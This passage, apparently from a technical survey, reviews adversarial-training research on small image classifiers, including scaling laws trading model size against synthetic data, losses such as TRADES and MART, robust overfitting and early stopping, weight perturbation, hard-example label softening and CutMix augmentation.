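A larger network also takes more arithmetic per image. Bartoldson and colleagues found that training a network with $N$ parameters on $D$ images takes about $7822\,ND$ FLOPs, so on a fixed compute budget a larger network must train on fewer images. The loss is lowest at an intermediate network size, which they call the compute-optimal size.

Data can replace parameters only if the data is good. With good images, the optimal model size and number of images both grew roughly as the square root of compute. With the worst images, the best use of extra compute was mostly to add parameters (the exponents were 0.73 for model size and 0.27 for data).

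The most robust standard WideResNet on CIFAR-10 before this work was a WRN-70-16 from 2023 that used 50 million synthetic images and reached 70.69% under AutoAttack. (A WideResNet with a modified design had reached 71.07%.) By every method of estimation that Bartoldson and colleagues tried, the WRN-70-16 was too large for its compute budget. So they spent the same compute on smaller networks and more images:

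| Network | Parameters | Images seen in training | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | about 100 million | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-12 | 178 million | 150 million | 71.41% |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | about 340 million | 71.59% |

The WRN-82-8 has less than a third of the parameters of the WRN-70-16 and is 0.9 points more robust, with almost the same clean accuracy (93.11% against 93.25%). This is among the best results in the field for anyone who has to deploy a small network. The older network's extra parameters gave no benefit that the same compute couldn't provide through training on more images.

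Part of the 0.9 points is probably unrelated to size, since the fitted formula accounts for only about 0.4 of them. The newer networks also used up to 300 million different images from three generators, and Bartoldson and colleagues had tuned the learning rate and batch size for large datasets.

The comparison also holds compute equal rather than data. If the WRN-70-16 had also been trained on 340 million images, the formula predicts it would score 1.6 points higher than the WRN-82-8, using 3.4 times as much training compute. The closest to a real test is the WRN-94-16, which Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 500 million images with about seven times the compute of the WRN-82-8. It reached 73.71%, 2.1 points higher than the WRN-82-8. The small network beat a large one trained on too few images for its size, but a large network trained on enough images still does better.

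### The exchange rate between size and data

Suppose a designer starts from the compute-optimal network, with $N^*$ parameters and $D^*$ images, and wants to deploy a smaller one that is just as robust. The new network has a fraction $\omega_N$ of the parameters. How many times more images, $\omega_D$, does it need? Its loss has to equal the original loss:

$$\frac{A}{(\omega_N N^*)^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{(\omega_D D^*)^{\beta}}=\frac{A}{N^{*\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{*\beta}}.$$

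At the compute-optimal point, a 1% increase in parameters lowers the loss by as much as a 1% increase in images, since otherwise it would pay to shift compute from one to the other. This means that $\alpha A/N^{*\alpha}=\beta B'/D^{*\beta}$. Substituting and solving for $\omega_D$ gives

$$\omega_D=\Big(1-\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\big(\omega_N^{-\alpha}-1\big)\Big)^{-1/\beta}.$$

A network of half the optimal size has a size term $2^{0.24}=1.18$ times as large as the optimal network's, so the data term has to fall by about 17% to make up for it. The data term falls slowly, as $D^{-0.23}$, so a 17% cut takes 2.3 times as many images. The smaller network needs half as much arithmetic per image, so total training compute goes up by about 14%. Bartoldson and colleagues give the increase as about 10%, which corresponds to 2.2 times as many images. The difference is small enough to come from rounding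 in the published constants.

Halving the network is cheap, then, at least in compute. Further cuts quickly stop being cheap:

| Size relative to the optimum | Images needed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.3 times | 1.14 times |
| 1/4 | 7.9 times | 2.0 times |
| 1/10 | 210 times | 21 times |
| 1/20 | no number is enough | – |

The last row has no solution because the data term can't go below zero. Infinitely many images would remove that term entirely and nothing more. The most the size term can grow, if the total is to stay the same, is therefore a factor of $1+\alpha/\beta$, or about 2.04. Setting $\omega_N^{-\alpha}$ equal to this gives the smallest workable fraction:

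$$\omega_N=\Big(1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\Big)^{-1/\alpha}=2.04^{-1/0.24}\approx 0.051.$$

A model smaller than about 5% of the compute-optimal size can't match the compute-optimal model's loss, however much data it is trained on. If the optimal size is 79 million parameters, the minimum is about 4 million. Bartoldson and colleagues' alternative fits put the minimum between 4.6% and 5.3% of the optimal size.

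This floor comes from the form of the fitted formula, not from a measurement. Nobody has trained a network with 4 million parameters on billions of images to see where it stops improving. A different formula could fit the same runs about as well and have a different floor, or none.

The formula may also be unreliable for small networks. Bartoldson and colleagues excluded runs with fewer than 100 million parameters, more than 10 million images and an FID below 10 from the fit, because small networks underfitted the large datasets and the WRN-28-4 had higher losses than the formula gives. Putting the runs back hardly changed the constants, but these runs are the most relevant to replacing parameters with data. Since the actual losses were higher, the table probably underestimates how many images very small networks need. The WRN-82-8 also falls in the excluded region but did very well, so underfitting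 does not seem to be a serious problem at 79 million parameters.

The floor on model size also rises as the best models improve, because the optimal size grows with compute. By the formula, the WRN-28-4 could match the old WRN-70-16 only with an impractically large number of images. It could never match the WRN-94-16, because its size term alone (0.158) exceeds the sum of the WRN-94-16's size and data terms (0.134). A WRN-28-10 could match the WRN-94-16 in principle, but would need about 21 billion images, more than forty times as many as the WRN-94-16 was trained on.

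### The plateau near 90%

With perfect synthetic images (an FID of zero), $E'$ is 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90% in the regression. That would be the limit for a WideResNet of any size with any amount of data. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the remaining 10% to attacked images that no longer match their labels, and the people they tested on attacked images also averaged about 90%.

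The second formula, which includes the quality limit, has $E=0.52$, giving a plateau of about 87%. The plateau is therefore uncertain by a few points, even if the curve keeps its shape so far beyond the data. Image quality matters more, since the first formula levels off at about 84% at an FID of 1.65, the best score for any of their generators.

Getting close to the plateau on CIFAR-10 would take an impractical amount of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would require about $10^{30}$ FLOPs even with perfect images, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 GPUs. By their formulas, this compute would train a network of about 3 trillion parameters on 45 trillion images. Their largest run used a little over $10^{21}$ FLOPs. They conclude that better training algorithms and architectures are needed. This is encouraging for work at a fixed parameter budget,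 since adding parameters won't solve the problem either.

### Weaker returns in an earlier study

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that extra compute improves robustness even less. They trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, with between 36 and 266 million parameters, and varied the loss function, the activation function, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether the training set included a million synthetic images. They then fitted a power law to the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of compute. The exponent was 0.01, so ten times the compute would raise a network's accuracy from 60% to about 61.4%.

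For comparison, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, fitted a straight line to published WideResNets, including those of Bartoldson and colleagues, and found a gain of 4.2 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Differences in training data help reconcile the two results. The networks on Stalder and colleagues' line used more images as compute increased, up to 500 million. The 2023 study never used more than a million synthetic images, so its extra compute went into bigger networks, more attack steps and more passes over the same images. Compute seems to help mainly when it comes with new data. Debenedetti and colleagues also noticed that their runs scaled much better with synthetic images than without them.

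They also trained a simple statistical model to predict a network's robust accuracy from its settings. The most predictive settings were the use of synthetic data, the loss function and the number of parameters. Without synthetic data, the choice of loss and whether the weights were averaged over time made a large difference. With synthetic data, those choices mattered less and size mattered more. This counts against the idea that data can replace parameters. A network short of data gains little from being large, so adding data can make the advantage of size easier to see.

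Debenedetti and colleagues also had trouble reproducing earlier work. They rebuilt a published WRN-70-16 recipe from 2021 with what they believed were the same settings and got 59.92% under AutoAttack, while the original paper reports 63.58%. They checked the code and settings repeatedly but never found the cause. Stalder and colleagues found a similar gap that they couldn't explain. Their WRN-28-10, trained with 20 million synthetic images, reached 64.40%, while RobustBench lists 67.31% for a network of the same size with the same number of images.

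These shortfalls, of 3.7 and 2.9 points, are as large as the advantage of a WRN-70-16 over a WRN-28-10. Factors other than size can therefore determine which network scores higher when a small network from one group is compared with a large one from another. Neither Debenedetti and colleagues nor Stalder and colleagues had the resources to repeat their large training runs and measure how much results vary by chance.

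Stalder and colleagues' main proposal adds no learned parameters. It adds random noise to each image and then smooths the image with an edge-preserving filter, during both training and inference. This raised their WRN-28-10's accuracy from 64.40% to 73.08% under AutoAttack, and to 70.9% under the version of AutoAttack for models with random components. Taken at face value, that gain is larger than the gain from a sevenfold increase in parameters. But they suspect that the filter causes some gradient masking, although part of the gain survived an attack they designed to get around it. The advantage also shrinks by about a point with each tenfold increase in training compute.

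### Other datasets and architectures

Bartoldson and colleagues said their results needed testing on other data and models, such as vision transformers on ImageNet. Later scaling studies have done only some of that testing.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to separate the effects of model size and data on ImageNet. The study took 36 existing models, with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters and 1.2 million to 22 billion training images, and measured how often a changed image fooled a model that had classified the original correctly. After accounting for larger models usually having larger training sets, it found that ten times the parameters lowered this rate by 12.5 percentage points, while ten times the data lowered it by only 0.46. By these estimates, a model half the size would need more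 than 100 million times the data to be equally robust.

That result shouldn't be compared with Bartoldson and colleagues' 2.3, because the 36 models had ordinary rather than adversarial training, and the changes, such as geometric masks, altered colours and blur, used no gradients and had no size limit. The models also differ in architecture, training method and how carefully their data was selected, and a fit with two variables can't separate these effects. Zimmerli and colleagues point out that, within a single architecture, the models trained on more data were almost always more robust.

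In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial training to CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, at a much larger scale than earlier work. Earlier groups had taken a finished CLIP model and briefly trained it against attacks on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues instead attacked the images throughout training on a web dataset of about a billion pictures. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, their model classified 60.0% of attacked images correctly, against 42.5% for the best earlier model, and clean accuracy was practically the same (74.8% and 74.9%). The experiment doesn't show how much of the 17.5-point gain came from the data, because the new model was also more than twice as large and took larger images as input.

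Only one recent study gives something like an exchange rate between parameters and data under adversarial training, and it concerns text. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much adversarial training spam classifiers of different sizes need before a standard gradient-guided attack succeeds less than 10% of the time. The classifiers are built from Pythia, a family of open language models. The compute needed grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the parameter count, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. Since the compute per training example is roughly proportional to $N$, the number of examples must have fallen as about $N^{-0.4}$. A classifier half the size would therefore need about a third more examples but about a third less total compute.

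This trade-off is much more favorable to small models than the one on CIFAR-10, probably because the target was modest enough for even the smallest classifier to reach. Bartoldson and colleagues set a harder test, in which a small network had to match the best loss achievable with a given amount of compute. The text experiment also had a limit, but it came from the training attack rather than model size, because no classifier of any size reached the target when trained against a weaker attack that tries random tokens.

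## Loss functions and weight-space methods for adversarial training

The loss function and weight averaging were among the settings that made a large difference in Debenedetti and colleagues' runs, and neither adds parameters to the deployed network. Plain adversarial training penalises the network only for assigning too little probability to the correct label of an attacked image. Later methods change what the loss penalises or how training moves through the space of possible weights.

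### TRADES

A network can misclassify an attacked image for two reasons. It may get the image wrong even without an attack, or it may classify the clean image correctly when the image lies so close to a decision boundary that a small change pushes it across. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give a toy case in which reducing one kind of error increases the other. The inputs are points on a line divided into intervals of length $\epsilon$, and the correct label alternates between two classes from one interval to the next. A classifier that labels every interval correctly makes no clean errors, but an attacker can always push a point into a neighboring interval, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is right half the time, with or without an attack.

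Their loss, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error. If $p(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the classes for image $x$, and $y$ is the correct class, the loss is

$$-\log p_y(x)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_k p_k(x)\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x')}$, which is zero when the clean and attacked predictions match and grows as they move apart. The attack therefore searches for the image whose prediction differs most from the clean one, regardless of the correct label. It must start from a slightly noisy copy of the image because the gradient of the divergence is zero at the clean image.

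The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the loss penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images. Suppose there are two classes and training could lead to either of two networks. Network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.70 on the clean image and 0.45 under attack, so the attack succeeds. Network B gives it 0.58 and 0.52, so the attack fails. The clean losses are 0.357 for A and 0.545 for B, and the divergences are 0.127 and 0.007. The total loss is the clean loss plus $\beta$ times the divergence. With $\beta=1$, the totals are 0.48 for A and 0.55 for B, so training favours A. With $\beta=6$, they are 1.12 and 0.59, so training favours B.

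Zhang and colleagues measured the same trade-off in a ResNet-18, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10:

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the value from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4, while raising it from 3 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only one point and lowers clean accuracy by two.

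With $\beta=6$, a WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES reaches 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under PGD-20. TRADES adds no parameters, and its PGD-20 result is almost ten points above the 47.04% scored by the network from Mądry and colleagues. Most of that difference has little to do with the loss, as the work on overfitting below explains.

### MART and the improved divergence losses

TRADES applies the same $\beta$ to every image. MART, or misclassification-aware adversarial training, penalises disagreement more heavily on images that the network already gets wrong:

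$$-\log p_y(x')-\log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x')\Big)+\lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

The factor $1-p_y(x)$ is a weight that increases as the network gives a clean image's correct class a lower probability. At a probability of 0.95 the weight is 0.05, and at 0.30 it is 0.70, fourteen times as much. The first two terms act on the attacked image, raising the probability of the correct class and lowering that of the most probable wrong class.

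Whether MART helps depends on the attack. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, trained a WRN-34-10 with each loss and kept the best checkpoint, the saved copy of the weights with the highest robust accuracy:

| Loss | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.07% | 56.10% | 52.60% |
| TRADES | 84.65% | 56.33% | 53.08% |
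| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 51.10% |

MART scores 2.5 points higher than plain adversarial training under PGD-20 but 1.5 points lower under AutoAttack. PGD-20 follows the gradient of the ordinary loss, and MART seems to make that gradient less useful to an attacker without making the network correspondingly more robust. A gain measured only with PGD should therefore count for less than one measured with AutoAttack.

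Cui and colleagues kept the KL divergence but took it apart. Write $z$ for the scores that the network computes from the clean image, before turning them into probabilities, and $z'$ for the scores from the attacked one. Differentiating the divergence with respect to $z'_i$ gives $p_i(x')-p_i(x)$. This is the gradient of an ordinary cross-entropy loss whose target is the clean prediction instead of a single label. Differentiating with respect to $z_i$ gives

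$$p_i(x)\sum_j p_j(x)\big[(z_i-z_j)-(z'_i-z'_j)\big],$$

which is the gradient of a weighted squared error between the gaps separating the classes' scores before and after the attack. Cui and colleagues' decoupled KL loss (DKL) is the sum of these two pieces. It has the same gradient as the KL divergence, so replacing one with the other can't change the trained network at all. Its use is that the pieces can now be adjusted separately. The improved version, IKL, takes the weights in the squared error from averages over a whole class, so that one odd image distorts them less. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses IKL to fine-tune CIFAR-10 networks that are already robust, for a single pass over the data.

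More elaborate losses still bring gains of a point or two. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) alter each training image to make the network more confident in the correct label, then use that confident prediction as the target for the attacked image. They noticed that the extra confidence often comes from the background, so their method, HICAT, subtracts part of the score that the background produces on its own. A separate ResNet-18, needed only during training, sets how much to subtract for each image. HICAT reached 54.56% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 1.5 points above the group's earlier method, which always subtracted the whole background score.

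### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Ordinary networks usually go on improving, or at least do not get worse, when training continues long after they fit the training set. Adversarial training behaves differently. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked robust accuracy on test images throughout training and found that it peaked shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) and then fell, while the loss on attacked training images kept improving. They called this robust overfitting. These are the robust accuracies under PGD:

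| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The eight-point loss on CIFAR-10 is more than twice WRN-70-16's advantage over WRN-28-10. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent this loss and also lowered peak accuracy.

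Early stopping is the obvious remedy. To choose the stopping point without using the test set, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images, attacked them regularly during training, and kept the weights that did best on them. For a PreActResNet-18, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. The method needs almost no extra computation and can even shorten training.

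It also changes how TRADES compares with plain adversarial training. The published TRADES result came from an early checkpoint, while the network it was compared with had trained to the end. When Rice and colleagues ran the TRADES code to completion, robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. When they stopped plain adversarial training of a WRN-28-10 at its best point, it reached 57.7% under PGD-20, slightly above the published TRADES result. With both methods at their best checkpoints, TRADES leads by only half a point under AutoAttack in the table above.

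Much of the 14-point improvement between the oldest and newest WRN-34-10 training methods, described earlier, may come from keeping the best checkpoint. RobustBench lists 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' method, while Wu, Xia and Wang got 52.60% from plain adversarial training by keeping the best checkpoint. Both runs use the same loss function, though other settings may differ.

Smaller networks also overfit during adversarial training. Rice and colleagues trained WideResNets of many widths and found a large gap between the best and final checkpoints at every one. Early stopping therefore helps at every width, though wider networks still had better best checkpoints. They also tried standard remedies for overfitting, including penalties on large weights, masking out patches of images (cutout), and blending pairs of images (mixup), but at the end of training none of these matched early stopping.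 Only extra training images, combined with early stopping, clearly beat early stopping alone.

The overfitting that Mądry and colleagues saw in networks trained on one-step attacks is a different failure, now called catastrophic overfitting. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) note in *SORA* that it often sets in within a single pass over the data, and they prevent it by adjusting the attack step size during training.

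### Weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation

Early stopping loses any useful learning that happens after the peak. At the best checkpoint in Wu, Xia and Wang's experiment, the network correctly classified only about 60% of attacked training images, roughly 20 percentage points fewer than at the end of training. Two weight-space methods are designed to allow longer training without the overfitting.

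Stochastic weight averaging saves the weights at several points late in training and deploys their average, which cancels much of the noise in individual updates. Training requires storing a second copy of the weights, but the deployed model is a single network of the original size. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that adding weight averaging to their own method raised a WRN-28-10's robust accuracy under adaptive auto attack (A3) from 53.98% to 55.91%, and its clean accuracy by about a percentage point.

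Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), the method that Wu, Xia and Wang proposed, attacks the weights as well as the images. They had noticed that as robust overfitting sets in, the training loss becomes sharper around the current weights, meaning that small changes to the weights raise it more. AWP asks for weights whose loss stays low even after the worst small change. One training step works like this:

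1. Attack the batch of images with ten steps of PGD, as usual.
2. Compute the gradient of the batch's loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights in the direction that *raises* the loss. For each layer $l$, with weights $w_l$ and change $v_l$, the step is

$$v_l\leftarrow\Pi_\gamma\Big(v_l+\eta\,\frac{\nabla_{v_l}L}{\|\nabla_{v_l}L\|}\,\|w_l\|\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the projection $\Pi_\gamma$ keeps $\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|$.

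3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the shifted weights $w+v$, use it to update the weights, and then subtract $v$ again.

The limit is relative to each layer because multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten doesn't change the function a ReLU network computes. An absolute limit would treat these equivalent networks differently. With $\gamma=0.005$, a layer whose weights have norm 20 can move by at most 0.1. The direction of the change matters far more than its size, since random changes to the weights had almost no effect until they were about a hundred times larger, and by then they made the network hard to train.

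A single step on the weights was enough, and it lengthened training by about 8%. This is expected because an ordinary training step already needs about eleven gradient computations, ten for the attack and one for the update.

On the WRN-34-10, AWP raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.60% to 54.04% with plain adversarial training, from 53.08% to 56.17% with TRADES, and from 51.10% to 54.23% with MART. The choice of loss matters more once overfitting is controlled. TRADES beats plain adversarial training by 2.1 points with AWP and by 0.5 points without it.

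For a PreActResNet-18 under PGD-20, Wu, Xia and Wang found that AWP raised robust accuracy at the final checkpoint by about ten points, from 44.44% to 54.73%, but at the best checkpoint by 2.6 points, from 52.79% to 55.39% (with a smaller $\gamma$). *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) concludes from similar experiments that the benefit comes mainly from suppressing robust overfitting. Large perturbations made even the best checkpoint worse, and the paper suggests this is because the network has to use capacity to resist changes to its weights. If that is right, $\gamma$ must be chosen more carefully for a small network.

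### Hard training examples

Lee and colleagues argue that while a network's test accuracy falls during robust overfitting, the network is memorizing hard examples. These are the training images it misclassifies most often throughout training.

The analysis starts with a simplified classification problem. Normal examples have one strong feature that an attacker can't reverse and many weak ones that an attacker can. Instead of the strong feature, hard examples have a memorization feature, which looks strong on the training images but is weak on new ones. With $m$ normal and $n$ hard examples, adversarial training of a linear classifier puts weight on the strong feature in proportion to $m$ and on the memorization feature in proportion to $n$. According to the theorems, as $n$ grows, robust accuracy on new images falls for both normal and hard examples, while clean accuracy falls for normal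 examples and rises for hard ones.

Memorizing hard examples lowers robust accuracy only through a constant bias in the classifier's score. New normal examples have a memorization feature of exactly zero, so the weight on that feature doesn't directly affect their scores. But the weight vector has a fixed total length, so this leaves less weight for the strong feature, which makes the bias matter more. Suppose the strong feature still averages 1 after the attack, with a standard deviation of 1, and the bias is 0.5. Robust accuracy is then 81.2% with no hard examples and 78.6% with as many hard examples as normal ones. If the bias is zero, robust accuracy is the same in both cases. The theorems also assume that hard examples contain nothing robust to learn, which already implies much of the conclusion, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorems.

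For the main test, Lee and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with the 10,000 hardest or 10,000 easiest of the 50,000 images removed:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (A3) |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing a fifth of the training data made the network more robust but lowered its clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Other tests also suggest memorization. Under attack, the network correctly classified almost all of the 5,000 hardest images when they were in the training set and almost none when they were left out. Giving those images random labels hardly changed robust accuracy on the test set, so the network can't have learned much of use from their correct labels. Adversarial training on the 10,000 hardest images alone gave 8.68% robust accuracy,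 which is worse than guessing, although ordinary training on the same images gave 77.60% clean accuracy.

According to the theorem, removing more hard examples always helps. In practice, the benefit peaked when about 20% of the data was removed and then declined, presumably because real images don't divide cleanly into two kinds. The best cut-off also depended on the strength of the attack. Lee and colleagues therefore keep every image and soften the labels of the hard ones. They train for 90 epochs (passes over the data) and count how often the network misclassifies each clean image. They rescale the counts to a difficulty $s$ between 0 and 1, and from then on the target probability for the correct class is $1-(1-\lambda)s$, with the rest spread over the other classes. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, the hardest image gets a target of 0.7, an image with $s = 0.5$ gets 0.85, and the easiest gets 1.

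This raised accuracy under A3 from 51.80% to 54.03% with plain adversarial training and from 54.08% to 55.19% with TRADES. Softening every label by the same average amount gave only 51.99% with plain adversarial training, so the targeting matters. On top of AWP, the gain shrank to about half a point (55.54% to 56.09%), which suggests that the two methods fix largely the same problem. On SVHN, the method added 23.7 points under PGD but only 6.8 under A3, which again shows that weak attacks can overstate gains in robustness.

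Such methods may suit small networks, because the law of robustness places no limit on a network that does not memorize noisy labels. Some hard examples are correctly labelled, but a network can still fit them only by memorizing them.

### Growing a network during training

The methods so far all train a network of fixed size. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPE*, start with a narrow network and widen it during training. They reason that a network with all its parameters available at once may settle early into an inefficient way of fitting the attacked images.

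GRAPE uses a ResNet-18, which has eight residual blocks. Each block adds the output of its internal layers to its input. GRAPE starts with a quarter of the usual number of channels inside each block. At regular intervals it picks one block and widens it by a factor of $4^{1/10}$, or about 15%, so ten widenings bring a block to its normal width. The new channels have random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so widening doesn't change the function the network computes until training updates the weights.

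To choose which block to widen, GRAPE estimates how many independent directions each block's output uses on attacked images. It computes the singular values of the block's outputs for a batch, which measure how much the outputs vary in each direction, and scales them to sum to one. The exponential of their entropy is the effective rank. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while one dominant value gives a rank near 1. GRAPE divides each block's effective rank by its current number of internal channels and widens the block with the highest ratio.

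The full method also smooths the loss with respect to the weights, using a technique based on AWP that gives more attention to vulnerable images. Ye and colleagues tested the parts separately:

| Method | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 100% | 82.74% | 51.70% |
| Guided growth only | 75% | 82.82% | 53.28% |
| Smoothing only | 100% | 81.71% | 56.05% |
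| Smoothing and growth in a fixed order | 100% | 82.51% | 56.52% |
| Smoothing and guided growth (GRAPE) | 79% | 82.43% | 56.94% |

GRAPE gained 5.2 points with 21% fewer parameters, but smoothing alone accounts for 4.35 of those points. Growth added 1.6 points without smoothing and 0.9 with it. The fixed-order version is the cleanest test of gradual growth because it ends with the same architecture as the ordinary ResNet-18. It scored 0.47 points higher than smoothing alone. Wu, Xia and Wang report standard deviations of up to 0.4 points across five runs of similar networks, so this difference could be due to chance.

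GRAPE reduces parameters more than computation. Its inference FLOPs are within 1% of the ordinary ResNet-18's, so it must have placed more of its channels in the early blocks, where each weight requires more arithmetic. Huang and colleagues got a similar benefit by designing the network that way from the start. Ye and colleagues list as limitations that they did not run AutoAttack and tested only one dataset and network size. Given MART's results, the five-point gain under PGD-20 could easily be smaller under AutoAttack.

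### Gains at different sizes and with extra data

Wu, Xia and Wang trained a small and a large network using plain adversarial training with and without AWP, which allows a direct comparison between the two networks. The figures are for the best checkpoints under PGD-20, and the parameter counts are approximate.

| Network | Parameters | Without AWP | With AWP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | 52.79% | 55.39% | 2.60 |
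| WRN-34-10 | 46 million | 56.10% | 58.14% | 2.04 |

Training the small network with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) closes almost 80% of the gap to a large network that has had only plain adversarial training. But when both networks use AWP, the gap shrinks only from 3.3 points to 2.75, or by about a sixth.

TRADES seems to favour the larger network, if anything. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 5 on the ResNet-18 increased robust accuracy by 6.0 points and reduced clean accuracy by 5.3. Raising it over a slightly wider range, from 1 to 6, on the WRN-34-10 increased robust accuracy by 7.5 points and reduced clean accuracy by 3.7. HICAT's advantage over its predecessor was also slightly larger on a WRN-34-10 (1.7 points) than on the smaller ResNet-50 (1.3 points).

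Extra training images reduce the gains from all of these methods. Papers usually test this with robust self-training (RST), in which an ordinary classifier labels typically 500,000 unlabelled photographs and the robust network trains on them along with CIFAR-10.

| Method | Attack | Gain without extra images | Gain with RST |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP, added to TRADES | AutoAttack | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Softer labels for hard examples, added to TRADES | A3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
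| HICAT, over its predecessor | AutoAttack | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The networks with RST were all WRN-28-10, while AWP and HICAT used a WRN-34-10 without RST, so the columns aren't perfectly matched. The pattern still makes sense, because extra images also reduce robust overfitting and leave less of it for the other methods to prevent. AWP, whose benefit comes mostly from preventing overfitting, lost the most.

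These extra images were real photographs. For synthetic images, the best evidence comes from Debenedetti and colleagues, who found that the loss function and weight averaging matter less once the training set includes such images. A better loss or weight averaging can therefore still improve a small network trained on synthetic data, but probably by less than the gains above, most of which come from experiments with only the 50,000 original images.

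## Data augmentation and synthetic training images

Many of the methods in the previous section limit the damage from training for a long time on only 50,000 images. Another approach is to give the network more images, either by altering existing ones or by generating new ones. Neither adds parameters to the deployed network.

Robust classification needs more training data than ordinary classification because an attacker can exploit many small errors in the weights at once. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for a simple two-class problem in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). Inputs in one class average $\theta$ and those in the other average $-\theta$, where each of the $d$ entries of $\theta$ is about 1 in size. Every entry of an input has random noise of size about $d^{1/4}$. A linear classifier that uses a single labelled example as its weights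 gets 99% of new inputs right, because the noise mostly cancels when the classifier adds up the entries. But an attacker who can move every entry by $\epsilon$ can shift the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' sizes, and most of that sum comes from noise. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so robustness takes about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples. No learning algorithm can achieve robustness with far fewer, whatever model it uses, so extra parameters can't make up for the missing data.

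Real images show a similar pattern. In Schmidt and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a network correctly classified almost every attacked training image but only 47% of attacked test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so most of the failure to generalize was specific to robustness.

### CutMix with weight averaging

Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of its images. Adversarial training has long used random crops. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found that a WRN-28-10 reached 53.66% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random crops and 42.27% with no augmentation. But Rice and colleagues, among others, had found that stronger alterations did no better than early stopping.

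Rebuffi and colleagues traced this to the way weight averaging and overfitting interact. Some strong augmentations prevent robust overfitting but don't raise the accuracy of the best single checkpoint, so anyone who keeps only that checkpoint sees no benefit. Weight averaging can use the later checkpoints too. After each training step, it updates the averaged weights $\theta'$ as follows:

$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\theta'+(1-\tau)\theta.$$

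With $\tau=0.999$, the weight average covers roughly the last thousand steps. Averaging works best when the checkpoints are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three checkpoints from one run with strong augmentation. The checkpoints had nearly equal robust accuracy, but on the 10,000 test images, each made an average of 888 errors that the other two didn't. With crops alone, the best $\tau$ was 0.9925, or about the last 130 steps, because longer averages included too many overfitted weights.

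The most effective augmentation was CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. If a 16-by-16 patch of a dog covers a quarter of a 32-by-32 cat picture, the target is 75% cat and 25% dog. On the WRN-28-10, CutMix gained 3.1 points over crops, while MixUp, which blends whole images, gained 0.9. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending destroys fine detail needed for robustness, whereas CutMix preserves it within each patch.

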